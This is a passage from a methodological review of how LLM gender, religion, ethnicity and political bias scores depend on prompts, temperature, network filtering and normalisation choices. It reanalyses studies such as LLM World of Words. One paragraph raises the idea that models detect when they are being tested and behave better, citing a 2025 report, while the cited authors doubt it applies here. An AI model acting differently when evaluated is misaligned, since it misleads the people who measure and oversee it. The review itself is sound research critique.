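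distance = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

The distance is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. It averaged about 0.5 for most of the models. Mentioning gender generally had a larger effect than adding an instruction, except in Llama 3.1 8B.

Gao and Kreiss take an average of 0.5 to mean that the model's choice of pronoun changes in roughly half of the test cases. That doesn't follow, as three invented cases show:

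| "He" / "she" / "they" before | After | Distance | Most likely pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.40 / 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.50 | Still "he" |
| 0.75 / 0.05 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.50 | "He" becomes "they" |
| 0.51 / 0.00 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.00 / 0.51 | 0.02 | "He" becomes "they" |

The distance is the amount of probability that moves from one pronoun to another. It would equal the share of changed choices only if the model always put all its probability on a single pronoun. Otherwise, an average distance of 0.5 is possible whether every top choice changes or none does. That average is still a large effect, since half of the probability has moved, but finding the share of changed choices requires counting them directly.

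In all six models, "he" became less likely and "they" more likely when the prompt mentioned gender or gave an instruction, while the change in "she" varied between models. Part of this comes from the prompts themselves. In the multiple-choice task, the options included "He" and "She" but not "They" when the prompt didn't mention gender, and "They" replaced "She" when it did. A model could therefore hardly have moved towards "she" in that task, and "they" was available only in the condition where it was expected to increase. Most of these comparisons change the task as well as hinting at its purpose, because asking for a gendered pronoun is a different request from asking for a word.

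Gao and Kreiss ran a cleaner test by repeating two earlier bias studies with small edits. One was P-AT (Onorati et al., 2023), in which a model has to say, for example, whether women or men prefer to study a certain subject. They put the words "Gender Bias Test:" in front of each prompt, changed nothing else, and ran it on Flan-T5, a family of small open models. On one of the test's word sets, the bias score of the largest version fell from 0.80 to 0.19, and that of the smaller Flan-T5-large changed sign, from 0.42 to −0.10.

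It isn't clear that the models became fairer, because the variety of their answers also fell, in all four sizes of Flan-T5 and on both word sets reported. A model that gives nearly the same answer to every question will get a low bias score because its answers no longer depend on the stereotype.

One explanation for such results is that models detect when they are being tested and behave better. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that LLMs can often detect when they are being evaluated. Gao and Kreiss decline to draw that conclusion from their data. Text about gender bias probably uses pronouns differently from other text, and a model that has learned this difference would shift towards "they" without detecting a test.

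Researchers sometimes explicitly tell the model to avoid stereotypes. Hida and colleagues tested 12 sentences that do this, such as "Note that the sentence does not rely on stereotypes." Without any of these sentences, Llama2-13b-chat had an average bias score of 4.06 on the open BBQ items, where a positive score means more stereotyped than anti-stereotyped answers. With them, the score ranged from 1.03 to 5.25 depending on the sentence, so at least one made the bias slightly worse. Which sentences worked best also depended on the format of the rest of the prompt. For mpt-7b-instruct, the correlation between the sentences' effects in two formats ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, depending on the formats compared. A sentence that reduces bias in one format may increase it in another, even when the formats differ only in the wording of the instruction or the case of the option letters.

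### One prompt or many, for the same number of answers

If scores depend this much on the prompt, a researcher with a limited budget has to choose between asking many questions with one prompt and spreading them over many prompts. Gan and colleagues tested this tradeoff with their main dataset. They wrote 20 templates for each of 20 conditions, plus one neutral template, for a total of 401. Five conditions change the task, five change the tone, five give the model a role, such as data scientist or policy maker, and five attribute the statement to someone else, such as the media or a famous person. Using every template with 200 statements and eight models produced 641,600 responses.

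Gan and colleagues then defined a reference score for each model as the equally weighted average of its scores in 18 of the conditions. This average excludes two conditions in which the model replies in free text, and the single neutral template. It covers 360 templates and 200 statements, or 72,000 answers per model. To test how close a study could get to the reference score with only 200 answers, they drew that many from each model's existing answers in three ways, repeating each draw 10,000 times.

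| Design | Which 200 answers | Mean error, in points | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template | All 200 statements under one randomly chosen template | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Random sample | 200 combinations of statement and template from the whole set | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| Stratified sample | 11 or 12 statements from each of the 18 conditions, with one template per condition | 1.75 | 5.5% |

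Spreading the same number of answers over many templates cut the error by more than 80%. Carefully balancing the answers across conditions reduced the error almost no further, and for rankings it did slightly worse than plain random sampling. Intermediate designs had intermediate errors, 6.28 points with four conditions and 3.80 with nine.

The random sample's mean error of 1.86 points is about as small as 200 answers allow. By the sampling-error formula in the previous section, 200 random answers from a model with a reference score of 14% have a standard error of 2.5 points, which corresponds to a mean error of about 2. The same calculation for all eight models gives an average of 1.87, almost exactly the value in the table. Nearly all of the 10.63-point error comes from the choice of template, so using the same template with more statements would not remove it.

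The reference score averages conditions that Gan and colleagues chose and weighted equally, and people who use these models may rarely write prompts like these, so the score is not a model's true level of bias. A random sample of the 360 templates was also bound to come close to their average. Testing whether 200 varied prompts would predict a model's answers to a new kind of prompt would require templates that the reference doesn't include.

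Even so, the reference can reveal a misleading choice of prompt. GPT-OSS 20B agreed with the fewest stereotypes under all five direct questions, yet it had the highest reference score of the eight models, at 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, at 4%. Using one template is also much riskier for some models than for others. It produced a mean error of 21.5 points for GPT-OSS 20B and 2.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

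### Associations that mostly held

The test closest to the word association tasks in this report comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. Their LLM Word Association Test gives a model two labels for social groups, such as the names Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office". The model has to write one of the two labels after each word. The bias score is:

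bias = (share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype) − 1

Suppose the list has seven wedding words and seven office words. If the model gives Julia five wedding words and one office word, Ben gets the remaining two wedding words and six office words. The score is 5/6 + 6/8 − 1, or 0.58. A perfect split along stereotyped lines scores 1, and an even mix scores 0.

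Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 50 runs for each. They repeated everything with two variations of the prompt, and once more with synonyms in place of the original words. These are each model's average scores over the stereotypes:

| Model | Original | Variation 1 | Variation 2 | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
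| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

All 32 averages are positive. The two Claude models and GPT-4 are always the top three, though their order changes, and Llama 2 Chat 7B is always last. The sizes of the averages are less stable. Llama 2 Chat 13B's score doubled under both variations, and Alpaca's highest score is almost three times its lowest.

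Averages over 21 stereotypes are bound to vary less than the scores for individual stereotypes, and most studies of bias examine one stereotype at a time. On gender and career, GPT-4 scored 0.76 with the original prompt, 0.92 and 0.90 with the variations, and 0.17 with synonyms. All four scores are positive, but a reader would draw very different conclusions from 0.92 and 0.17. The synonym test also changes the words that the model sorts, so it measures both whether the prompt matters and whether the association extends to related words.

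The most extreme case in Bai and colleagues' supplementary results is GPT-4's association of Arab and Muslim names with negative words. The original prompt gave a score of −1, the strongest possible association against the stereotype, and the interval over the 50 runs had zero width. The other three versions of the prompt gave 0.21, 0.12 and 0.16, with intervals that include zero. An earlier pilot had given 0.56. The −1 may be a scoring error, since other extreme scores in the same tables are 0.998 and never exactly 1. Either way, comparing the result with just one other version of the prompt reveals a problem that 50 runs of the original did not.

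Su and colleagues found similar stability in their study of places. They pooled all 50 answers for each place, ten from each of five prompts, and kept the places where the pooled answers leaned significantly towards one gender. For GPT-3.5, 90% of these places leaned the same way under every prompt, compared with 83% for GPT-4 and only 43% for Llama3-8B, the model with the large order effect. Across all six models, the figure comes to about 72%.

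These percentages are probably somewhat too high. Places whose answers flip between prompts tend to have pooled answers near half and half, so they drop out before anyone checks whether they are stable. Using some prompts to pick the strong associations and others to check them would avoid this. The broad result is still plausible, because if a model answers "women" for a beauty salon nearly every time, another wording would have to change many of those answers to reverse the association.

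In a separate test, Su and colleagues offered "neither" as a third answer. This changes the task, because it gives the model a way to decline, and it greatly reduced the visible bias. GPT-3.5 answered "neither" more than 80% of the time. In 186 of the 434 combinations of seven models and 62 places, the model never named a gender. In the other 248, the answers that named a gender favoured the same one as before, with at most six reversals.

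## Bias measured in word association networks

Building a word association network adds several steps between a model's answers and its bias score. Abramski and colleagues provide the most detailed example. They applied the same steps to answers from people and three models to compare their scores. They used a single prompt to collect all the models' associations. They also made several choices after collecting the models' answers, and at least one changed the results.

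### Two matching datasets

The human data come from Small World of Words, a project in which participants see a cue and give the first three words that come to mind. The English dataset has 100 sets of responses for each of 12,282 cues. The project also covers other languages. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) compares networks in German, Dutch, English, Rioplatense Spanish and Mandarin and finds a similar structure in all five, with short routes between words and more clustering than in a random network.

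LLM World of Words is the matching English dataset of model responses. Abramski and colleagues gave the same cues 100 times each to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the prompt with the "sea" example. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The temperature is unknown, although preliminary tests by Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it was not the default of 1. In the version of the dataset paper published in *Scientific Data* in May 2025, Abramski and colleagues acknowledge that outputs "may be highly sensitive to variations in prompts".

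The cleaning rules described earlier also affect the cues. Turning plurals into singulars and correcting spelling merged some of them, which left 11,545. Merged cues in the human data then had more than 100 sets of responses, so Abramski and colleagues drew 100 at random. Llama 3 sometimes produced fewer than 100, and they filled the gaps with blanks. The published paper and the later bias study give the same sizes for the final networks:

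| | People | Mistral | Llama 3 | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different responses | 116,640 | 41,369 | 105,367 | 15,275 |
| Edges before filtering | 1,164,026 | 417,697 | 770,458 | 77,698 |
| Nodes after filtering | 24,308 | 20,339 | 38,987 | 15,596 |
| Edges after filtering | 317,344 | 199,103 | 546,866 | 64,599 |
| Edges shared with the human network | – | 23% | 13% | 15% |

The last row counts only edges between words that both networks contain, and gives the share of those edges that appear in both.

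Whether the human or the Llama 3 network is larger depends on filtering. The human network had 51% more edges before filtering, but Llama 3's had 72% more afterward, because people had given so many rare responses. In their 2025 bias study, Abramski and colleagues nonetheless take the size of Llama 3's network as a sign of how rich its associations are.

Haiku's network has fewer than six edges per cue, although each cue received up to 300 responses. Haiku may have fewer associations than people do, or the sampling settings may have kept its less likely associations from appearing. These explanations can't be distinguished using one dataset generated at one unknown temperature.

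The filters can also let through errors caused by the prompt. Mistral copied the stray responses "input" and "output" from the prompt's example. Both words are in WordNet, so they stay in the network wherever Mistral gave them at least twice for the same cue. If "input" is a response to both "flower" and "monkey", those two words are only two steps apart, and activation can pass between them through an unrelated word.

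### How far the activation spreads

The first section's example of spreading activation stopped after two steps. In their networks, Abramski and colleagues use twice the diameter, which is the length of the longest shortest route between any two words. The example's network of "man", "woman", "nurse" and "doctor" has a diameter of 2, so their rule would give four steps, again starting with 100 units:

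| Steps | "Doctor", starting from "man" | "Doctor", starting from "woman" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 10.00 | 7.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 12.13 | 11.63 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 14.26 | 14.15 | 0.11 |

With enough steps, "doctor" would end up with 22.2 units from either starting point, because activation in a connected network eventually settles in proportion to each word's total edge weight. Activation takes longer to settle in a network of 20,000 words, but the raw differences still depend on when the researcher stops. Since the number of steps depends on the network's diameter, the simulation can also run for different numbers of steps on two networks.

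The final bias score doesn't necessarily shrink with the raw differences. Abramski and colleagues use the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size and then compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. If every difference became a hundred times smaller, the ranks and the effect size would stay the same. The reported values fit a common formula for this effect size:

effect size = Z ÷ √n

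Here Z is the test's standard score and n is the number of differences. With 125 differences, all in the same direction, Z is 9.70 and the effect size is 0.87, the highest possible value. A high effect size therefore means the differences are consistent in direction, but they may be tiny.

### Gender stereotypes in people and models

The gender method uses the pairs woman/man, female/male, girl/boy, mother/father and feminine/masculine. Its 50 adjectives, 25 feminine and 25 masculine, come from a study of gendered wording in job advertisements. The feminine adjectives include "gentle", "emotional" and "nagging", and the masculine ones include "forceful", "logical" and "reckless". Each set's score is positive if its adjectives tend to receive more activation from the gender they are stereotypically associated with.

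The published dataset paper does not include the gender results. The December 2024 draft by Abramski and colleagues gives them as numbers, and the 2025 bias study shows the same pattern in charts.

| Effect size | People | Mistral | Llama 3 | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine adjectives | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Masculine adjectives | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.41 |

All eight scores are in the stereotyped direction. People have the highest scores overall and Mistral the lowest, although Llama 3 scores slightly higher than people on the masculine adjectives. Individual words can go against the stereotype. In Haiku's network, for example, "courageous" is much closer to "female" than to "male".

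Llama 3's two scores are hard to interpret because feminine and masculine adjectives have separate scores. If every adjective in its network were somewhat closer to the male words, the masculine score would rise and the feminine score would fall, even if the network linked "gentle" and "forceful" to men equally. Subtracting one set's shift towards male words from the other's would remove this general pull.

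The choice of gender words also affects the bias score. In all four networks, "masculine" is close to many of the masculine adjectives, while "father" is far from many of them. "Masculine" partly means having the qualities people expect of men, so its link to "forceful" may reflect the word's meaning more than a belief about men. Leaving out each pair of gender words in turn would show how much the score depends on any one pair.

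An earlier pilot, *LLM-Generated Word Association Norms* (Abramski, Lavorati and colleagues, 2024), judged Mistral's ten most frequent responses to "man" and "woman" to be much more stereotyped than people's. Mistral's responses to "woman" included "makeup", "beauty" and "fashion", while the top human responses were "man", "female" and "girl". The later method instead found a weaker bias in Mistral than in people. Both comparisons used Mistral 7B and essentially the same human data, but they measured different things. "Makeup" isn't one of the 50 adjectives, so it can affect the later score only by passing activation to other words.

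The pilot also compared two prompts. One gave Mistral the cue alone, and the other also asked it to answer as a person with the age, gender and other details of a real participant. Eight of the top ten responses to "woman" were the same under both prompts, but only four of the top ten for "man" were. Including the participant details removed "human", "male" and "person" from the top ten for "man" and added "car", "job" and "career". The contrast between the responses to "man" and "woman" therefore depends on the prompt.

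Only 30% of the edges between shared words appeared in both of Mistral's networks. Some of the difference probably comes from rare responses, which would vary even between two runs of the same prompt. Adding a profile also changes the model's task, so this isn't a test of paraphrasing. Still, the diameter was 9 in the first network and 11 in the second, so the later rule would give the second network 22 steps instead of 18.

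### Religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation

For identities with more than two groups, Abramski and colleagues use ratings of how positive or negative people find each word. They activate a group's name, such as "christian", and test whether words that receive more activation have higher ratings. If so, the group's name is closer to positive words. A second test measures how much the groups differ from one another.

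| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | "Buddhist" and "Christian" positive, "Jewish" neutral, "Muslim" and "atheist" negative | "Muslim" more positive and "Buddhist" less positive than in the human network |
| Ethnicity | "European" most positive, "African" most negative | "African" negative in all three, "European" not the most positive |
| Sexual orientation | Almost no difference | Differences in all three; in Llama 3, "lesbian" and "gay" more positive, "bisexual" more negative |

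In Mistral and Llama 3, "Muslim" is even more positive than "Christian". Abramski and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for a bias when training the models. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the same model before and after the corrective training.

Words with several meanings are another problem because each word has only one node. Abramski and colleagues give the examples of "black" and "white", which are also colours. "Straight", one of their four words for sexual orientation, has the same problem, since its neighbours may include words about lines and roads.

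### Political parties and the choice of norm

The party analysis starts from "democrat" and "republican" and compares how much activation reaches nearly 1,000 words for each of eight emotions. In the human network, words for anger, disgust, fear and sadness are closer to "republican", and words for trust are closer to "democrat". In Llama 3's network, all eight emotions lean the opposite way from the human network. Haiku's network is the most neutral. Trust leans towards "republican" in all three models.

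These results depend on how Abramski and colleagues rescale the activation. For gender, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, they use the column-then-row rescaling described earlier, which divides by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). For the parties, they divide by the L1 norm (the sum).

An invented example shows how the two norms can disagree. Both columns add up to 100 units, but more of the activation from "democrat" stays on the starting word.

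| | From "democrat" | From "republican" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting word | 70 | 40 |
| politics | 5 | 20 |
| party | 5 | 20 |
| hope | 11 | 9 |
| fight | 9 | 11 |
| "Hope" after L1 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| "Fight" after L1 | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| "Hope" after L2 | 0.153 | 0.176 |
| "Fight" after L2 | 0.125 | 0.216 |

"Hope" leans towards "democrat" under L1 but towards "republican" under L2, while "fight" leans towards "republican" under both. Spreading activation moves units around without adding or removing any, so the two columns have the same sum and L1 divides both by the same number. L2 divides by a larger number when the activation is concentrated on fewer words, here 71.8 for "democrat" and 51.0 for "republican". This lowers every value in the "democrat" column relative to the "republican" column. The row step then divides both values for a word by the same number, so it can't change which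 way the word leans.

Something like this may have happened in the real data. When Abramski and colleagues used L2, all eight emotions within each network leaned towards the same party. In the human network, that party was the Republicans. The four negative emotions therefore leaned towards the Republicans under both norms, but trust did so only under L2.

Abramski and colleagues call the L2 result odd because it places joy and sadness on the same side. They chose L1 because its results better fit Robert Plutchik's theory of emotions, under which opposite emotions should attach to opposite parties. They report both sets of results and describe the choice as a limitation of the method. But because they picked the norm for this reason, they can't also count the split between joy and sadness in the human data as evidence that the method works. The theory doesn't determine which party is linked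 to which emotion, so the human result could still have gone in either direction.

The theory also may not apply to models. Even with L1, all eight emotions in Mistral's network lean towards "republican", though not all significantly. A better reason to use L1 is that it leaves the raw comparison between the two parties unchanged, and a researcher could give this reason before seeing any results. It would also apply to the other analyses, where Abramski and colleagues report similar patterns with both norms.

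### One network for each model

Six of the eight gender scores have p-values below 0.001, and the other two are below 0.05. The weakest is Llama 3's score for feminine adjectives. By the effect-size formula, its p-value would be about 0.09 in a two-sided test, so it seems to be significant only in a one-sided test in the expected direction.

All of these p-values assume that the 125 differences in each set are independent, but each adjective appears in five of them and each pair of gender words in 25. "Woman", "female" and "girl" are also likely to be close together in the network and pass activation to one another. If the differences for the five pairs were perfectly correlated, the 125 differences would contain only as much information as 25. With the same effect sizes, Mistral's two scores would then have p-values of 0.11 and 0.32, Llama 3's feminine score 0.44, and Haiku's masculine score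 a borderline 0.04. The other four, including both human scores, would remain below 0.001.

This is only a rough check, and the true overlap between the pairs is unknown. The adjectives also overlap, since "gentle", "kind", "tender" and "warm" probably share many neighbours. The strongest gender scores would probably survive a test that allowed for these overlaps, but Mistral's might not.

Even a corrected p-value would not account for the effect of the prompt, because the test estimates chance variation from differences between words in one network, built with one prompt. If the "sea" example, or the instruction to keep answers short, made a model's responses to "woman" more stereotyped, that effect would be included in the model's measured bias. Using more adjectives would make the p-value smaller without removing the prompt's effect. Gan and colleagues found that nearly all the error in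 their one-template design came from the choice of template, but the equivalent error cannot be estimated from a single network.

### The case for the method

Abramski and colleagues make three main arguments for their approach: it agrees with human reaction times, it allows a direct comparison with people, and it shows the routes between words.

The evidence from reaction times looks very strong at first. The comparison used 50 target words, each paired with a related and an unrelated starting word, such as "reef" and "snob" for "coral". The effect sizes for activation were between 0.86 and 0.87 in all four networks. The maximum for 50 pairs is 0.87, so the related word produced more activation for almost every target word.

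However, the 50 targets appear to be the clearest and easiest examples from a much larger dataset, since the draft lists them in order of how much the related word sped people up, from 1.46 standard deviations down to 0.68. The correlations between activation and reaction time also pool related and unrelated pairs, so they could arise even if activation didn't predict reaction time within either group. All four networks passed about equally well, although the models' networks shared at most 23% of their edges with the human one. A network can therefore pass this test and still be wrong about whether "compassionate" is closer to "mother" or "father", and bias scores depend on small differences like this.

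The method's clearest advantage is that it allows comparison with people. Psychologists usually measure people's implicit bias with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly they sort words into categories. Researchers can't easily compare those times with a model's answers, and Bai and colleagues warned against making this comparison with their own word-sorting test. Abramski and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same cues, cleaning rules and calculations for people and models. However, the human responses to a cue come from about 100 people, while the model's come from 100 repeats of one prompt. An edge weight of 20 therefore means that about 20 people made the association in the human network, but that one model made it 20 times in the model's network.

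The paths between words can help explain why a score is high. Abramski and colleagues trace the paths from "feminine" and "masculine" to "compassionate" and "forceful", and find that they are usually shorter for the stereotyped pairs. In the human network, the paths for the unstereotyped pairs pass through words related to sex, which don't appear on Haiku's paths. Tracing paths could also reveal one that runs through "input". But Haiku's network has only a fifth as many edges as the human one, so its paths would tend to be longer and simpler whatever its associations were. One rare response can also create or remove a shortcut, so a path is weak evidence about the model unless it appears under several prompts.

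### Associations, definitions and categories

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, applied the gender method to three kinds of network: association networks, definition networks that link each word to the words in its definition, and category networks that link words to their synonyms, opposites, and broader and narrower terms. They treated associations as reflecting fast, automatic thinking (System 1), and definitions and categories as reflecting slower, deliberate thinking (System 2). Bias was lower in the human definition and category networks than in the human association network. In Mistral and Llama 3, they found no consistent relationship between network type and bias.

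They conclude that certain kinds of knowledge help to regulate bias in people but not in LLMs. The human evidence is weaker than in the earlier studies because the human definitions and categories come from WordNet, a reference work whose editors had reasons to leave stereotypes out, while the associations come from ordinary participants. The lower bias in the definitions and categories may therefore reflect how people write dictionaries rather than how they think when they slow down. For the models, each kind of network also needed different prompts, so a change in bias could come from the kind of knowledge or from the prompts.

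### A later study that uses the same responses

Other researchers have begun to reuse LLM World of Words. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) argues that people and models associate abstract ideas with men and concrete ones with women. Most of its evidence comes from online text and about 11 million images, but it also tests this claim on both association datasets.

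They matched each cue to human ratings of how concrete it is. They then scored each response by whether its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, is closer to words such as "man" and "he" or to words such as "woman" and "she". They repeated the scoring with 12 embedding models. If the idea is right, more concrete cues should have more feminine responses, giving a negative correlation. The average correlation was −0.22 for Llama 3, −0.18 for Haiku, −0.14 for Mistral and −0.18 for people. These effects are small. A correlation of −0.18 means that concreteness accounts for about 3% of the variation between cues.

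Of the 60 correlations, 51 were negative and significant, six were not significant and three were positive. All three positive correlations came from applying one embedding model, ConceptNet, to the LLMs' responses. The result for people is less well replicated than it appears from the count, because Guilbeault and Desikan treat the human responses in the two datasets as separate sources. Abramski and colleagues made one set by cleaning the other, so the results from the two were bound to agree.

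The study doesn't build a network, so the number of steps, the choice of norm and the filter for rare responses can't affect its results. But it still relies on the models' responses, which were generated with a single prompt at an unknown temperature. All 12 embedding models score the same responses, so their agreement shows that the result is fairly robust to the scoring method, but not whether it would hold with a different prompt. Guilbeault and Desikan describe removing blanks and copies of the cue, but not stray words such as "input" and "output". If Mistral gave these words equally often after every cue, they would make the cues' scores more alike and weaken the correlation. If it gave them more often after abstract cues, they could strengthen or weaken the correlation, depending on whether the embedding models place them closer to the male or the female words.

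## Experiments on temperature and task wording in association data

The bias scores from LLM World of Words come from one prompt and one unreported temperature. Other researchers have collected associations or word lists at several temperatures, or with different information in the prompt. They measured how much the responses changed but did not compute bias scores. Their measurements are relevant because bias networks are built from responses.

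### Associations at four temperatures

Rodriguez and colleagues used the LLM World of Words prompting procedure with Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B at temperatures of 0.3, 1, 1.5 and 2. They drew 500 cues at random from Small World of Words and kept 490 after cleaning. Each model received each cue 100 times at each temperature and gave three responses per call. They analyzed only the first response from each call, because a person's first response is the most immediate.

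They measured variability, which is the number of different first responses to a cue, and typicality, which is how common the responses are among people. The typicality of a response depends on the share of people who gave it:

typicality = (share of people who gave the response − mean share) ÷ standard deviation of the shares

The mean and standard deviation cover all the different human responses to that cue. A response that no human gave has a share of zero. A model's score for a cue is the average over its 100 responses.

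Suppose 100 people respond to "doctor", and 60 say "nurse" while 10 each say "hospital", "sick", "pill" and "coat". The mean share is 20% and the standard deviation is 20 percentage points. "Nurse" therefore has a typicality of 2, the other four words have −0.5, and any word that nobody gave has −1.

| 100 responses to "doctor" | Average typicality |
|---|---|
| The people's own responses | 1.0 |
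| "Nurse" every time | 2.0 |
| "Nurse" 50 times, "input" 50 times | 0.5 |

A model can therefore score higher than people by giving their most common answer more often than they do, so it resembles them only if its score matches theirs.

In the real data, people gave an average of 38.4 different first responses per cue, with a typicality of 1.67. The models' averages were as follows.

| Temperature | Mistral: different responses | Mistral: typicality | Llama: different responses | Llama: typicality | Qwen: different responses | Qwen: typicality |
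|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.62 | 1.5 | 2.07 | 1.1 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 | 6.8 | 1.81 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| 1.5 | 24.6 | 0.97 | 16.5 | 1.41 | 1.8 | 2.52 |
| 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 | 27.5 | 1.00 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

No setting matches people on both typicality and variability. At a temperature of 0.3, Mistral comes close to people's typicality but gives only 2.9 different responses per cue. At a temperature of 2, it comes close to their variability, but many of the added responses are ones that few or no people give.

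Temperature had very little effect on Qwen. At a temperature of 1, all 100 of its first responses to "beach" were "sand". Among people, 47% said "sand" and the rest gave 29 other words. Temperature can have this little effect when one response is far more probable than any other. If the top response has a probability of 99.99% at a temperature of 1 and the only alternative has 0.01%, doubling the temperature raises the alternative's probability to about 1%.

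Rodriguez and colleagues liken Qwen to a single typical person and the two smaller models to a group of individuals. They suggest that size explains the difference, which is plausible, but the three models come from three different companies, so training could also explain it. Qwen also isn't reliably typical, since its typicality varies between cues more than three times as much as people's does, and for some cues it keeps repeating a word that few people give.

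Temperature had little effect on other properties of the responses. Rodriguez and colleagues calculated relative frequency by dividing each response's frequency in Wikipedia by that of its cue, and relative concreteness by doing the same with human concreteness ratings. Temperature accounted for between 0.7% and 3.5% of the variation in relative frequency. It accounted for 0.3% of the variation in relative concreteness in Mistral and had no significant effect on it in the other two models. A researcher who checked only these properties might conclude that temperature doesn't matter, even though the number of different responses had risen twelvefold in Mistral and eighteenfold in Llama.

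LLM World of Words was probably not generated at the default temperature of 1, and the temperature may have differed between models. Before filtering, Llama 3's network in that dataset had 84% more edges than Mistral's, yet in the new data Mistral gave more distinct first responses than Llama at every temperature. Different temperatures could explain this, but so could the older dataset's use of compressed models and its inclusion of second and third responses in the edges. If the temperatures did differ, some of the apparent difference in bias between Mistral and Llama 3 could be due to settings.

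### What this implies for a network

Rodriguez and colleagues studied responses and built no networks, so the effects on a network have to be inferred. If only first responses became edges, Qwen's network at a temperature of 0.3 would have about one edge per cue, and Mistral's at 2 would have about 34 before filtering. Using all three responses would raise both numbers. The filter for edges of weight 1 would then remove more from Mistral's network, because 34 different words among 100 responses must include many that appear only once or twice.

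The new edges would also connect the network less well than those from human responses. At a temperature of 2, Mistral gave 9,749 different first responses across all 490 cues, compared with 9,175 from people, although people gave more different responses per cue. Each human response came up for an average of 2.05 cues, compared with 1.70 for Mistral's. A response given to only one cue is a dead end in the network unless it is also a cue, so a network built at a high temperature would probably have more dead ends than the human one.

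When Rodriguez and colleagues counted each different response once, however often the model gave it, Mistral's typicality fell from 1.36 at a temperature of 0.3 to −0.34 at 2. The human average on this version of the measure is 0 by definition. Unusual responses should therefore affect measures that ignore edge weights, such as degree, more than they affect spreading activation.

These data can't show what happens to the gender score, because the score needs ten gender words and 50 adjectives, and a random 4% of the cues would include only two or three of those 60 words. Repeating the whole design with all 12,282 cues would take nearly 15 million calls.

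### Temperature in lists of words

Psychologists also study associations with fluency tasks, in which people have a fixed time to list as many animals, or as many words beginning with a certain letter, as they can. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) used lists of words beginning with F from 106 people, who each had one minute. They asked models to imitate each person in turn, and tested 34 configurations of model, prompt and temperature.

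The 106 people produced 476 different words between them. The models produced far fewer:

| Temperature | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57 | 97 | – |
| 0.7 | 69 | 150 | 100 |
| 1.0 | – | 226 | 94 |
| 1.1 | 108 | – | – |
| 1.5 | 138 | – | – |

Raising the temperature increased the number of different words listed by GPT-4.1 and Claude but not by Grok-3. Temperature settings were also not comparable across models, since Claude at 0.3 listed more different words than GPT-4.1 at 0.7. Among OpenAI's models at 0.7, the number of different words fell with each generation, from 148 for GPT-3.5 to 128 for GPT-4o and 69 for GPT-4.1. If this trend has continued, newer models will need more than a higher temperature to produce a varied network.

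Mixing models didn't increase the variety of words. Qiu and colleagues combined lists from the five most varied configurations and got 225 different words, one fewer than from Claude alone at temperature 1.0. The models tend to repeat the same common words. People's most frequent word was "fun", which came up 34 times, while OpenAI's o3-mini produced "fast" 83 times.

*Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) examines how meaning changes from one word to the next in a list. It compares animal lists from 82 people with lists that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced at eight temperatures from 0 to 1. At each temperature, every model answered as 30 people with different occupations, and the list lengths followed those of the human lists.

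This study turns the words into embeddings instead of building a network. It measures how far the list moves with each new animal, how unpredictable the sequence of large and small moves is, and how widely the animals spread around their average meaning. People scored higher than all three models on all three measures. At some temperatures a model matched people on one measure, but no temperature made a model match them on all three. For example, Claude came closest to people on the size and unpredictability of its moves at temperatures of 0.75 and 0.9, but matched their spread only at 0.6.

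The matches at individual temperatures are weak evidence that GPT-4o resembles people. The size of its moves was statistically indistinguishable from people's at temperatures of 0, 0.45, 0.6 and 1.0, but differed at 0.15, 0.3, 0.75 and 0.9. A real effect of temperature would be unlikely to appear and disappear in this way. With 30 lists per temperature, the comparison could miss a real difference, and chance could easily determine which temperatures seem to match. A researcher who picked a temperature because its results looked human on one measure could be fitting noise.

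### Longer paths or shorter ones

Researchers can also build networks from the words in fluency lists, but studies that do this disagree about how models differ from people. In *The fluency-based semantic network of LLMs differs from humans*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared animal lists from 30 people with lists from five models. According to *Subcategory vs category fluency*, a later article on these tasks, the models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, LLaMA-2-70B and two sizes of LLaMA-3. The models' networks had longer paths, less clustering and higher modularity than the human network.

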